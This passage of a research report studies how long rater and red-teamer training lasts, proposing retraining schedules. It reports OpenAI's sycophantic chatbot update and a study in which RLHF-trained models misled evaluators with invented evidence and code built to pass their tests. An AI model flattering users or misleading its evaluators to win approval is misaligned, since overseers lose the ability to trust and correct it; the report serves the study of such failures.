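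OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it knew something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. But that version was also too flattering. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the restored version. OpenAI did not go back further because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

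Testers who compared the April version with its predecessor would therefore have used an already sycophantic model as their reference. Neither account covers how testers had judged the earlier version. A fixed set of acceptable answers would give testers a more stable reference than the latest release.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add evaluations for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Neither post mentions retraining the testers. That makes sense, because even perfectly trained testers cannot prevent a bad release if their findings cannot block it. In this case the testers had noticed something, and the failure came later, when the company decided what to do about it.

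### Wrong answers that became more convincing

The April update went wrong partly because OpenAI trained the model on users' approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had already examined how training for approval might affect the people who evaluate a model's answers. The study compared small language models before and after reinforcement learning on two tasks.

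In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators first practised on warm-up examples. They did not know which version of the model had produced an answer, and they were paid more for correct verdicts.

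For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers that evaluators approved | All verdicts that were wrong |
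|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, the models' answers were hardly more accurate, but evaluators approved them more often. The evaluators had not become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

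Evaluators' greater willingness to approve answers explains only part of the change. When the model was trained with general preferences as the reward, about half of its answers were right both before and after training. The error rates then imply that d′ fell from about 0.5 to about 0.1, so evaluators could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. This calculation is rough because the share of wrong answers approved was measured only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

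The evaluators' usual checks had stopped working. Before the model's training, an incorrect program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterwards incorrect programs could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests. The programs also contained fewer of the common slips that evaluators looked for first, and their code was harder to read. On the questions, the untrained model sometimes argued for one answer and then defended the other, which exposed the error. The trained model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence.

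### What later work found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, challenge the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. They found that the study's code cut the passages so short that, in about 86% to 88% of cases, the model could not have worked out the right answer. The reward model never saw the passage, and under these conditions a model can learn only to sound right.

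Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with general preferences as the reward, but used a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much, but perhaps not all, of the difference between the two studies.

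The critics re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. In the programming task, the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the model's programs, which may have encouraged dense code. In another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the programming result. The original researchers reply there that shortened inputs are common in practice. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people without time to check a long text.

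Given the critique, the experiment is a poor guide to how often normal training produces misleading models. But the evaluators did approve more wrong answers once the answers had changed, and the critique doesn't overturn that finding. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in real products when companies optimised for users' feedback.

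### Why rater training can age without forgetting

A rater's training can become less useful as the rater catches faults, because developers then train models to avoid those faults. The faults that remain are increasingly ones that raters miss.

Suppose a model's answers contain 100 obvious faults and 100 subtle ones. Raters catch 80% of the obvious faults and 20% of the subtle ones, and each round of training removes exactly the faults they catch.

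| | Obvious faults | Subtle faults | Share of all faults that raters catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| After one round | 20 | 80 | 32% |
| After two rounds | 4 | 64 | 24% |

These raters have forgotten nothing and would still catch half of the faults in the original answers. Their detection rate falls only because the mix of faults has changed. The model has also improved, with 68 faults left instead of 200, so a falling detection rate isn't always a bad sign. This example is simplified, since real training can also remove faults that nobody caught and introduce new ones.

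These raters need examples of what they currently miss, which someone with more time or better tools has to find first. Their detection also declines as the model is retrained rather than simply as time passes, much as lessons about one face generator become less useful when another replaces it. Nobody has measured how much detection falls with each new release of a commercial model.

### What organisations disclose about training

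*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes in some detail the procedures for testers in a pilot evaluation run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency. The pilot covered seven AI applications from five organisations. Red-teamers tried to make the applications fail, and a separate group of assessors then evaluated the results.

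According to NIST's training slides, annotators receive training, apply the scheme, give feedback and take part in calibration, and then someone else reviews their work. In the appendices of NIST's pilot report (2025), seven annotators covered 508 conversations. In their uncalibrated judgements, they found a violation in 29% of the cases where they gave a definite answer, and they marked another 111 cases as impossible to determine. In the calibrated judgements, the figure was 18% and no case remained undetermined.

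Calibration may have made the annotators more decisive, but these counts don't show whether it made them more accurate. The calibrated set was also less than half the size of the other, so the two may have contained different cases.

OpenAI's two posts and these NIST materials describe selection or training before the work and calibration during it, but they give no interval after which testers must retrain or requalify. Research projects follow a similar pattern. Wen and colleagues used error rates to check evaluators' skills, and *MENLO* retrained annotators who failed a practice test. A failed test is arguably a better reason to retrain someone than a scheduled date, but only if the test includes the current model's faults.

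Developers have also disclosed some of what they do for red-teamers' welfare. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, note that OpenAI stresses mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent when it describes its external red-teaming. In one study, Anthropic surveyed its red-teamers about their well-being, and they reported feeling positive about the work. Neither the support nor the survey shows whether red-teamers keep their skills.

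### How red-team skill ages

A rater has to recognise a fault in an existing answer, whereas a red-teamer has to think of a situation in which the model might fail, create it and then recognise the failure. Failures are not always easy to recognise. NIST asked its red-teamers whether it had been obvious when the application broke a rule, and told those who were unsure to answer "Rarely".

Red-teamers' knowledge of particular weaknesses loses value quickly because developers fix what red-teamers report. One man interviewed for *Organization Matters* recalled a manager telling the team to use their imagination, since engineers would already have fixed any strategy documented online. A red-teamer who remembers every attack that worked last year may therefore know few that still work. Developers can retest old weaknesses to check that the fixes have held, but this requires good records more than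 skilled people.

The ability to devise new tests probably lasts longer, as does knowledge of a field such as medicine. This is an inference from how the work changes, and it resembles the distinction Hahn and colleagues draw between an analyst's knowledge of one tool and their ability to connect evidence. No study has followed red-teamers over time to test this inference.

Another interviewee said that red-teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines and become less creative. A refresher on the company's own methods could strengthen this habit, which a newcomer or outsider might not have. Some companies do bring in outsiders, including one that recruits unusually aggressive users and places them among its professional red-teamers.

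Some red-teaming requires little creativity. One interviewee worked from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and private firms, and checked whether a chatbot would reproduce them. This skill should last as long as the list stays the same. But people who test only for listed terms are unlikely to discover harms that aren't on the list.

Decline is harder to measure in red-teamers than in raters. If a red-teamer finds ten faults in one model and four in its successor, the red-teamer may have got worse or the model may have got better. Planted items don't solve this, because they test whether red-teamers can recognize a fault but not whether they can devise ways to find new ones. A developer could have experienced red-teamers, recently trained ones and newcomers test the same new model for the same length of time. If the experienced group found fewer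 new faults than the recently trained group, that would suggest the experienced group's training had worn off, although the groups might also differ in talent.

An organisation may also ignore what its red-teamers find, as happened at OpenAI. Eleven interviewees said red-teaming began only after developers had built the software, when serious findings are expensive to act on. One recalled his boss hinting, on the fifth day of testing, that the team should let the defenders win. In another project, red-teamers found a flaw in a weather application, the developers could not repair it, and the company's leaders ordered the red-teamers to stop. A developer that counted only the faults its red-teamers reported could mistake the effect of such pressure for a loss of skill.

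### Turnover and strain

A team can also lose skill when trained people leave. If half the team leaves in a year and untrained people replace them, the average gain from training falls by half, even if those who stay forget nothing. This seems to be a practical concern, since one red team described in the interviews consisted entirely of four part-time interns.

Distress is one reason people leave. Pendse and colleagues point out that red-teamers read harmful material and often also play the part of someone who wants it. They cite interviews by Zhang and colleagues in which red-teamers reported guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts, and those who were better at the job felt worse about themselves. If the most capable people leave first as a result, a team loses more skill than the number of departures suggests, but no one appears to have measured this.

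A red-teamer in China said that men on her team who disliked reviewing AI-generated pornography moved to other work or resigned. Managers then gave the task to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. None of these accounts includes a turnover rate.

Testers who stay may start to judge differently. Content moderators, who review harmful posts for social media companies, often become emotionally desensitised, and some have adopted fringe views from the material, according to research that Pendse and colleagues cite. A desensitised red-teamer might show rater drift by describing a harmful answer as mild while still remembering every definition from the course.

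Pleasant conversations may affect testers too. In 2024, OpenAI gave outside red-teamers early access to a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the testers thanked the chatbot more often than before and told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. Testers who grow fond of a model may find it harder to judge whether it encourages unhealthy attachment.

Pendse and colleagues recommend varied assignments and regular debriefing, practices they borrow from social work and acting. Varied assignments would also give red-teamers new problems to think about, though less practice at each. Nobody has tested whether these measures reduce turnover among red-teamers or help them find more faults.

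*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that companies sometimes offer professional red-teamers counselling through employee assistance programmes, but that consistent support is difficult to provide when people work across several organisations and countries. Contact with others in similar roles may be one of the most effective protections. Non-disclosure agreements have historically kept workers from speaking about their conditions, which may be partly why there is little published evidence on how long red-teamers stay and how their work changes over time.

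## How long training lasts: estimates from the cases compared

Nobody has measured how fast training for raters or red-teamers wears off, so any estimate has to come from people who learned something similar. Training lost two-thirds of its effect in nine days in one case and almost none in five months in another. Some of that difference comes from when and how researchers tested people, but some of it seems to reflect a real difference in how long the training lasted.

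### The cases side by side

| Study | Skill taught | People | Delay | Gain remaining | Practice or feedback before the last test | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maertens and colleagues | Resisting one false claim (text) | 1,825 | 29 days | 38% | None | Yes |
| Maertens and colleagues | Spotting six techniques (game) | 674 | 9 days | 31% | None | Yes |
| Maertens and colleagues | Spotting emotional language (video) | 2,220 | 29 days | 78% | Immediate test | Yes |
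| Geissler and colleagues | Spotting AI-made images (tips) | 1,112 and 561 | 2 weeks | 38% to 68% | Immediate test | Yes |
| Reinheimer and colleagues | Spotting phishing (tutorial) | 232 | 4 and 8 months | 48% and 27% | Ordinary email | Only before the course |
| Berens and colleagues | Spotting phishing (online course) | 16 | 5 months | 86% | Immediate test | No |
| *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* | Spotting AI-made faces | 342 | 5 months | No significant loss | Immediate test | No |
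| *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* | CPR | 167 | 12 months | Not measured | Refreshers with live feedback | No |
| *How Annotation Trains Annotators* | Labelling influence techniques | 25 | 2 to 4 weeks | Not measured | Daily work, no answer key | No |
| Orchinik and Rand | Resisting a persuasive chatbot (warning) | 3,208 | None | Unknown | None | Yes |

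The results for the text, the game and the German phishing tutorial show decay most clearly, because different people took the test at each date and so nobody had practised on an earlier test.

The studies of annotators and chatbot warnings are the closest to a rater's work but provide the least evidence about retention. The warning that Orchinik and Rand tested lowered people's trust in generative AI by less than one point out of 100, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the warning protects people for longer than one conversation, it is probably because they remember it, not because they have become wary of chatbots in general.

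### From effect sizes to half-lives

If a training gain shrinks by the same proportion every day, from d₀ at the start to d₁ after t days, its half-life is

t × ln 2 / ln(d₀/d₁).

The effect of the text lesson fell from 0.739 to 0.384 in eight days, so its half-life is 8 × 0.693 / 0.655, or about 8 days. The same calculation gives very different half-lives for the other results.

| Lesson and test date | Effect straight after | Effect at the later test | Half-life |
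|---|---|---|---|
| Text, day 8 | 0.739 | 0.384 | about 8 days |
| Text, day 29 | 0.739 | 0.281 | about 21 days |
| Game, day 9 | 0.779 | 0.244 | about 5 days |
| Video, day 29 | 0.295 | 0.230 | about 81 days |

The margins of error are very wide. For the text, they run from roughly 5 to 37 days for the first figure and from 12 to 76 days for the second. The game's effect on day 9 could have been zero, which would make its half-life even shorter. The video's half-life could be as short as two or three weeks, or its effect could have not faded at all. The 81-day figure also comes from people who took an immediate test. In the experiment without that test, the video's effect was no longer significant within two weeks.

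A lesson that really decayed exponentially would have a single half-life, but the text lesson has two. A power curve fits it better. If the curve starts at 0.739 and passes through the day-8 result, its exponent is ln(0.739/0.384) / ln 9, or about 0.30, which gives

d(t) = 0.739(1 + t)^−0.30.

Adding 1 to the number of days gives the curve a finite value on day 0. The table compares this curve with an exponential through the same two points.

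| Day | Observed | Exponential | Power curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 29 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 120 | – | 0.00 | 0.18 |

Neither curve used the day-29 result, so the power curve's near-perfect prediction of it is encouraging, but this is one illustrative fit to three uncertain numbers. An exponential that starts at 0.69 and halves every 16 days misses all three observed values but stays inside all three confidence intervals. The evidence for an effect at day 29 is also weaker than the p-value of 0.009 suggests. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were only about twice as likely if the lesson still had an effect as if it had none. Maertens and colleagues call the decay comparable to an exponential forgetting curve, mainly meaning that people lose more in the first days than later.

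The choice of curve makes little difference at one month but a large one at four. On the power curve, half of the effect is gone by about day 9, but a quarter remains after more than three months. A half-life calculated from this same curve would be 8 days if people were tested on day 8, about 20 if tested on day 29, and nearly 60 if tested on day 120. Studies that test people later will therefore tend to report longer half-lives, even when the lessons are no more durable.

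### Why the results range from days to months

This effect of timing explains some of the gap between the inoculation and phishing studies. The German tutorial's scores at four, six and eight months each imply a half-life of about four months, some 14 times the text lesson's 8 days. (The score at twelve months implies ten months, but with groups this small the difference could be chance.) It is fairer to compare the two lessons at the same time after training. At four months, the tutorial's employees kept 48% of their gain, about twice the 24% that would remain on the text lesson's power curve. The employees may also have lost a good deal in the first weeks, when nobody tested them.

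The type of cue seems to explain much of the remaining difference. The best evidence comes from Berens and colleagues, because the same students learned to spot several tricks in one course and took the same tests. Five months later they had kept all of their gain on unrelated web addresses, about 80% of it on dangerous attachments and none of it on small misspellings. Dropout, motivation and practice can't easily explain a difference within the same 16 people, though the percentages are rough with so small a group. The face study also suggests that the type of cue matters, since 65% of the participants who described what they remembered after five months mentioned broad cues such as the overall style, while 43% mentioned local details or skin.

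The effect of practice is harder to assess. The phishing students and the people in the face study all practised during their lessons, and both groups kept their skills well. At the German office, instructors asked one person in the audience to justify each answer, so most employees could sit and listen. But the students' phishing exercises didn't explain mistakes, though some students asked for explanations. Neither the student study nor the face study compared the same lesson with and without practice, so the cues could explain why people kept their skills. The CPR trial did randomly assign people to practise more or less often, but it tested refreshers over a year, not practice within a first lesson.

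The evidence is better for testing people straight after the lesson. In the experiments by Capewell and colleagues, a measurable effect survived for two days only when people took an immediate test. The *Bad News* results fit this. Players who took no immediate test kept 31% of the effect after nine days, and a power curve fitted to that result predicts that about 13% would remain after two months. In an earlier experiment, players who took an immediate test still had about a third of the effect at two months, though that estimate is rough.

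The estimates also depend on what researchers measured, though the choice of statistic seems to matter less than the choice of task. Four months after the tutorial, the German employees caught 71% of phishing emails, keeping half of their gain in hits and about half of their gain in d′. The contrast between their announced test and the hospital's unannounced emails suggests that changing the task can completely change the result. A single score can also hide weak parts of a skill. In Silva and colleagues' six-month CPR results, students scored 99% for hand position but only 75% for compression depth.

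Dropout probably makes some lessons look more durable than they were. The online phishing course and the video have the highest retention figures, 86% and 78%, but their studies also lost the most participants, 65% and 60%. The text and game experiments lost just under half of theirs by day 30. The untrained group in the video experiment also shrank, which removes part of the bias, but the phishing study had no untrained group.

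Age is a less likely explanation, although 60% of the staff at the German office were over 50 and the students trained on phishing were about 25 on average. Reinheimer and colleagues cite two studies in which older people forgot pictures and words no faster than younger people over about two months.

### Estimates for raters and red-teamers

The estimates below are judgements based on these cases, and nobody has measured any of them directly. All except the fourth row assume that the faults to be spotted stay the same.

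| Who, and which skill | Estimate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Daily raters: common faults, with feedback | Little loss for one to three months | Moderate |
| Daily raters: rare or subtle faults, without feedback | Half of the gain gone within two weeks to four months | Low |
| Raters returning from a break | 35% to 85% of the gain left after one month, 25% to 50% after four | Low to moderate |
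| Red-teamers: knowledge of particular attacks | Useful for two or three months | Low |
| Red-teamers: ability to devise new tests | Lasts a year or more | Very low |

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* is the closest case to raters who work every day. Over four weeks, the time its annotators spent on each dialogue fell from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes. The experts marked slightly more techniques per dialogue (2.3, up from 2.1), and the non-experts slightly fewer (2.5, down from 2.7). Nothing suggests that their skill collapsed, but the study had no answer key, so a small decline would not have shown.

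The estimate is therefore also based on two groups whose work experts checked against correct answers. Exam markers stayed accurate for weeks, and errors in the larger meme-labelling team stayed below their first-week level until week 13. The estimate would be wrong if raters who get regular feedback lost d′ within a month or two on planted items of constant difficulty.

Tiredness may limit these raters before forgetting does. The annotators' ratings of their workload rose from 51 to 61 out of 100 between the first and last rounds, and they became less satisfied with their own performance. The researchers interpret this as a sign of learning, since people who know more notice more of their mistakes, but it could equally be a sign of strain.

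However, a rater who meets severe manipulation once a month, and never learns whether they caught it, gets hardly any practice at spotting it. The lower end of the range for such rare faults, two weeks, comes from the tips for spotting AI-made images, which lost roughly half of their benefit in that time. The game's half-life of five days is probably too pessimistic, since raters, unlike the players in that experiment, normally start using their training at once. The upper end comes from the German tutorial. Confidence in the range is low because judging ordinary answers all day might also keep a rater alert to unusual ones. If daily raters caught rare planted faults as reliably after six months as in their first week, this range would be far too short.

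For raters who return from leave or from another project, the German tutorial is the best guide. It taught employees a skill they needed at work, measured d′ and did not test the same people twice. Its 48% retention at four months is the highest estimate for that date, and if the same proportion was lost each month, about 83% would have remained after one month. The lowest estimates come from the text lesson's power curve, which gives 36% at one month and 24% at four. Lee describes the same general pattern in CPR, where several studies found that skills declined rapidly after a single course, although many follow-ups were short and some studies had a high risk of bias.

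The online phishing course's 86% after five months is the main evidence that this range is too low. A larger study with an untrained group and new test items could settle whether it is. If the study confirmed the 86%, raters could be away for half a year and lose little skill. The estimate covers only d′, and a returning rater's readiness to flag may also have changed.

A change of model could hurt a returning rater's performance more than the time away. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, people who took the general lesson gained 11 to 15 points less on single faces from the two newest generators than people who took a lesson on the specific generator. That gap is larger than any group's average loss over five months. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that a rater who comes back to a new model needs new examples even if they remember their earlier training well.

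No case in the comparison measures red-teamers. The estimates for raters should also apply to red-teamers when they judge whether a model's answer is harmful. How long their knowledge of particular attacks stays useful depends on how quickly developers fix weaknesses. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year, about one every ten weeks. The estimate of two or three months for this knowledge assumes that a typical update closes many of the known gaps. A developer could check this by running last year's successful attacks on its current model. If most of them still worked, red-teamers' knowledge would be going out of date much more slowly than the table suggests.

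The estimate for devising new tests is the weakest. It rests on interviews with red-teamers and the comparison with analysts of computer break-ins. Red-teamers who work regularly also practise this skill on every assignment. The estimate would fall if recently trained red-teamers consistently found more new faults in the same model than equally talented colleagues who had trained a year earlier.

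## Retraining schedules for rating and red-team work

The schedule below for retraining raters is an inference from studies of inoculation, phishing training and CPR training, and no published study has tested it.

### A proposed schedule for raters

| When | What the rater does |
|---|---|
| First week | Judges some answers with known faults and reads an explanation after each |
| Within two weeks | First refresher, 15 to 20 minutes |
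| About day 30 | Second refresher |
| Every three months after that | Further refreshers, as long as scores on planted items hold |
| Before rating a new model version | Practises on that model's own faults |
| After four weeks or more away | Takes a short test, then a refresher if the score is low |
| When scores on planted items drop | Has a refresher, once someone has checked the cause |

The early retraining dates have the most support. The text and game inoculations lost half or more of their effect within nine days, and Lain and colleagues cite earlier work that estimated the effect of a phishing exercise lasts roughly 10 to 30 days. The quarterly interval is based mainly on one CPR trial, in which refreshers worked better every three months than every six.

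A rater on a six-week contract would have only the first two refreshers. One who stayed for a year would have about five, taking less than two hours in total, plus any that the last three rows of the table require. If the model changes every ten weeks or so, as GPT-4o did, the sessions on new versions can replace the quarterly ones. Someone who has been away for four months has probably lost at least half of their gain, so they should skip the test and go straight to the refresher.

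### A separate version for red-teamers

Red-teamers need retraining whenever there are new faults to learn from, probably at each model release and about once a month in between. The monthly figure is a guess based on how quickly developers fix known weaknesses.

Red-teamers who learn their colleagues' methods in training sessions may start to look for faults in the same places. To reduce this risk, the person who found a fault could at first describe only the harm, and give the others an hour to produce it in their own way before everyone compares methods. A team could also excuse a few members from the sessions so that they keep an independent approach.

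Once or twice a year, the developer could give the team a model with a deliberately added fault. This would test whether red-teamers can still find an unfamiliar problem, which planted items cannot test.

### What a refresher should contain

A session could use ten or twelve recent answers, half faulty and half sound. After judging each one, the rater reads an explanation that points out the words or omission that make it faulty, or shows why a suspicious-looking answer is fine. Some of the sound answers should agree with a user who is right. The examples should be new, since rewatching the same inoculation video added almost nothing.

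Retraining that combines explanation with practice has better support than a warning about the threat. In the video experiment by Maertens and colleagues, a booster that re-explained the technique worked, but one that only warned about manipulation did not. *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation* (Leder, Schellinger and Maertens, 2024) reports the effect of adding feedback exercises to *Bad News* and the similar game *Harmony Square*. Players who did the exercises became better at telling real news from false than players who did not, mainly because they judged real news more accurately.

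In the Swiss phishing experiment, a bare warning did at least as well as a training page among employees who had already been trained. Experienced raters who can recognize flattery but have stopped looking for it might likewise need only a reminder instead of retraining, so any trial of the schedule should also test reminders.

Lain and colleagues also found that training material sent the next morning worked as well as material shown right after the mistake. A developer could therefore collect a rater's misses and explain them together the next day, without interrupting the work. Rewards seem less useful, since promising a box of chocolates for reporting phishing emails did not improve detection.

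Raters can learn between training sessions from feedback on items with known answers. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, tested several ways of spacing such items for online workers who drew boxes around faces in photographs. One schedule started with frequent items, spaced them further and further apart, and then settled at one in 20. Workers on this schedule drew boxes that overlapped with the correct ones by 75.7% on average, compared with 73.7% for workers without feedback. Showing workers their running score, paying bonuses and blocking those who kept failing raised this to 79.3%, though some of that gain may have come from removing the weakest workers.

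### How many planted items it takes

The schedule depends on knowing whether scores have held, which takes more planted items than one might expect. Suppose a rater normally catches 80% of faulty items and the developer wants to notice a fall to 70%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The number of faulty items it needs is

n = [(1.645√(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842√(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 109.

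The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-curve values for the two chosen probabilities. At five faulty items a day, the test takes 22 working days. The developer would raise an alarm if the rater caught 80 or fewer of the 109 items.

This assumes the developer knows the rater's normal hit rate. If the developer has to estimate that rate from a first batch of the same size, each batch needs about 231 items, or more than nine weeks of work.

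The developer also needs sound items to catch over-flagging. By the same formula, detecting a rise in false alarms from 20% to 30% takes another 109 items. Five items of each kind a day would be 5% of the work of a rater who judges 200 answers a day. Confirming a loss of skill takes longer. If false alarms stay at 20%, the fall in hits lowers d′ by 0.32, and detecting that drop with the same reliability takes about 245 items of each kind, or 49 working days at five a day.

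Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that sets the number of control questions at the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. For 4,400 answers in 22 days, this gives a smaller number, 66. But the rule comes from research on combining people's estimates of quantities such as prices, and 66 questions would often be too few to detect a ten-point fall in one rater's performance.

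Pooling judgements across raters reveals a decline much faster than tracking each rater separately. Twenty raters who each see five planted faults a day produce 100 judgements daily, so a developer could detect a ten-point fall across the team within days. The developer should still wait for about a week of data, because judgements by the same rater, or of the same item, tend to be alike and so provide less information than independent ones. The developer should also assign items to days at random, so that a harder batch doesn't look like a decline.

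A team's average score doesn't show which raters need help. If a quarter of the team falls from 80% to 40% and the rest stay at 80%, the average drops to 70%, the same as if everyone had fallen by 10 points. Scoring raters individually shows who has slipped, but it also produces false alarms. With 100 raters and a 5% monthly false-alarm rate, about five will trigger an alarm each month even if nobody's performance has changed. An individual alarm should therefore lead to a closer look at that rater's recent work, and to a refresher only if the problem is real.

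### When a refresher pays for itself

A short calculation shows how the best interval depends on cost. Let C be the cost of one session for one rater, G the daily value of the full training gain, and λ the rate at which the gain decays. If the gain decays exponentially and every session restores it completely, the average net value per day of a refresher every T days is

V(T) = [G(1 − e^(−λT))/λ − C] / T.

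This is highest where its slope is zero. Writing x for λT, that happens when

1 − e^(−x) − x·e^(−x) = Cλ/G.

Suppose a training session costs $60 in pay and preparation. A rater meets five faulty answers a day, and training raises the share they catch by 20 percentage points, so they catch one more fault each day. If each extra catch is worth $10 to the developer, G is 10. With a half-life of 60 days, λ is 0.0116 and the right-hand side is 0.069. Solving gives x ≈ 0.43, so T is about 37 days.

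| Days between refreshers | Average net value per day |
|---|---|
| 14 | $4.9 |
| 37 | $6.5 |
| 60 | $6.2 |
| 90 | $5.6 |
| 180 | $3.9 |

A refresher every 60 days is somewhat late but loses only about 5% of the best achievable value, so a developer can choose a reasonable interval without knowing the precise half-life. With the same costs, the best interval is 22 days if the half-life is two weeks, 50 days if it is four months and 84 days if it is a year. Quarterly sessions are close to ideal only if the gain fades very slowly, which is why the proposed schedule moves to them only when scores hold steady.

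The formula does not justify the two early refreshers, because on these figures a session every two weeks is worth less than one every three months. The early sessions make sense if they slow later forgetting, as the spacing effect suggests, but the formula does not account for this because it treats every session as identical.

The model's other assumptions are also doubtful. A short session may not restore the whole gain, the faults may change before people forget how to spot them, and forgetting often starts fast and then slows. Replacing the exponential with the power curve fitted to the text inoculation gives a best interval of about 55 days, because much of what a session restores fades quickly and the rest lasts a long time. The hardest number to supply is G, because few developers can say how much detecting one more flattering answer is worth. If G were $2.50, the best interval would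 roughly double.

### Can raters recognise the planted items?

Raters who learn which items are planted can take care over those, rush the rest, and still score very well on the developer's checks. Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that colluding workers can easily exploit the limited number of test questions in a job. Hettiachchi and colleagues also warn that workers can flag items that show feedback and share them with others.

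The developer can make planted items harder to recognise by drawing them from the current model's real output, so that they resemble the rest of the work, and by using a large pool. An item should leave the pool once a rater has seen its explanation, so the items used for teaching must be kept separate from those used for measurement. To check whether scores on planted items still reflect ordinary work, experts could relabel a random sample of each rater's ordinary work. A rater who does far better on planted items than on that sample has probably learned to recognise them.

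### Do boosters only make people suspicious?

Some inoculation games made players distrust true and false headlines alike, and a bad refresher could do the same to raters. The latest evidence is more reassuring about this harm than about the benefit of training. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave 749 Americans one of five briefings or control conditions. The fullest briefing described 13 groups of persuasion strategies, gave participants practice on three claims with feedback, and told them that a persuasive style does not prove a claim false.

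People's belief in true claims was almost identical in every group, between 5.08 and 5.09 on a seven-point scale. The full briefing widened the gap between their ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, which was not significant. The gain was 0.42 points for claims on unfamiliar topics and almost nothing for familiar ones. Everyone gave their ratings in the same session, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts.

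The reminder that style is not proof may be important. When Guo and colleagues gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash the list of strategies without the reminder, the gap between its ratings of true and false claims halved because it rated true claims lower. With the reminder, the gap more than doubled compared with no briefing. The list alone did no such harm to people's ratings, but a refresher on flattery could easily include a sentence saying a warm answer may still be correct. Raters' scores on the planted items that are sound would show whether they had become too suspicious anyway.

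### Would the money do more elsewhere?

AI assistance is the strongest alternative use of the retraining budget. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini for factual errors. They then used the AI's judgment where its confidence was high and left the other 280 sentences to people.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
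|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the uncertain cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

A majority vote alone added 5.5 points but required paying for five or six ratings per sentence. The AI added much more, so a developer that has to choose between refresher training and a good AI fact-checker should probably buy the fact-checker.

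However, the value of assistance depended on the raters' skill. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy rose to 82.7%. The AI's evidence no longer helped them with the uncertain cases, and showing them its reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Practice may explain the rise, or weaker raters may have left the pool. Either way, people were still deciding the hardest cases, where refreshers would matter most. The study concerned facts that anyone can look up, and nobody has shown that the same arrangement works for flattery.

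Specialist raters may learn more from the work itself. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, the experts listed an average of 3.3 possible consequences of each attempt at influence in the second round, up from 2.3, while the non-experts stayed at about 2.5. The experts' longer lists weren't necessarily more accurate. In the worked example, refreshers every 37 days cost about $1.60 per rater per day, and the extra pay for a specialist would normally be many times that. Hiring specialists makes sense where ordinary raters cannot judge the answer at all, as with medical advice, but not as a way to prevent forgetting.

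Rotating people between tasks could help if their work declines because they are bored or tired. In experiments by Hettiachchi and colleagues, work quality fell as people completed more tasks if they got no feedback or got it only at the start, but it stayed steady if they kept getting feedback. This suggests trying regular feedback before rotation, although the experiments did not test rotation. A rater who returns to a task after a month away may also need a refresher, so rotation can create some of the retraining it is meant to avoid.

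### What European law requires

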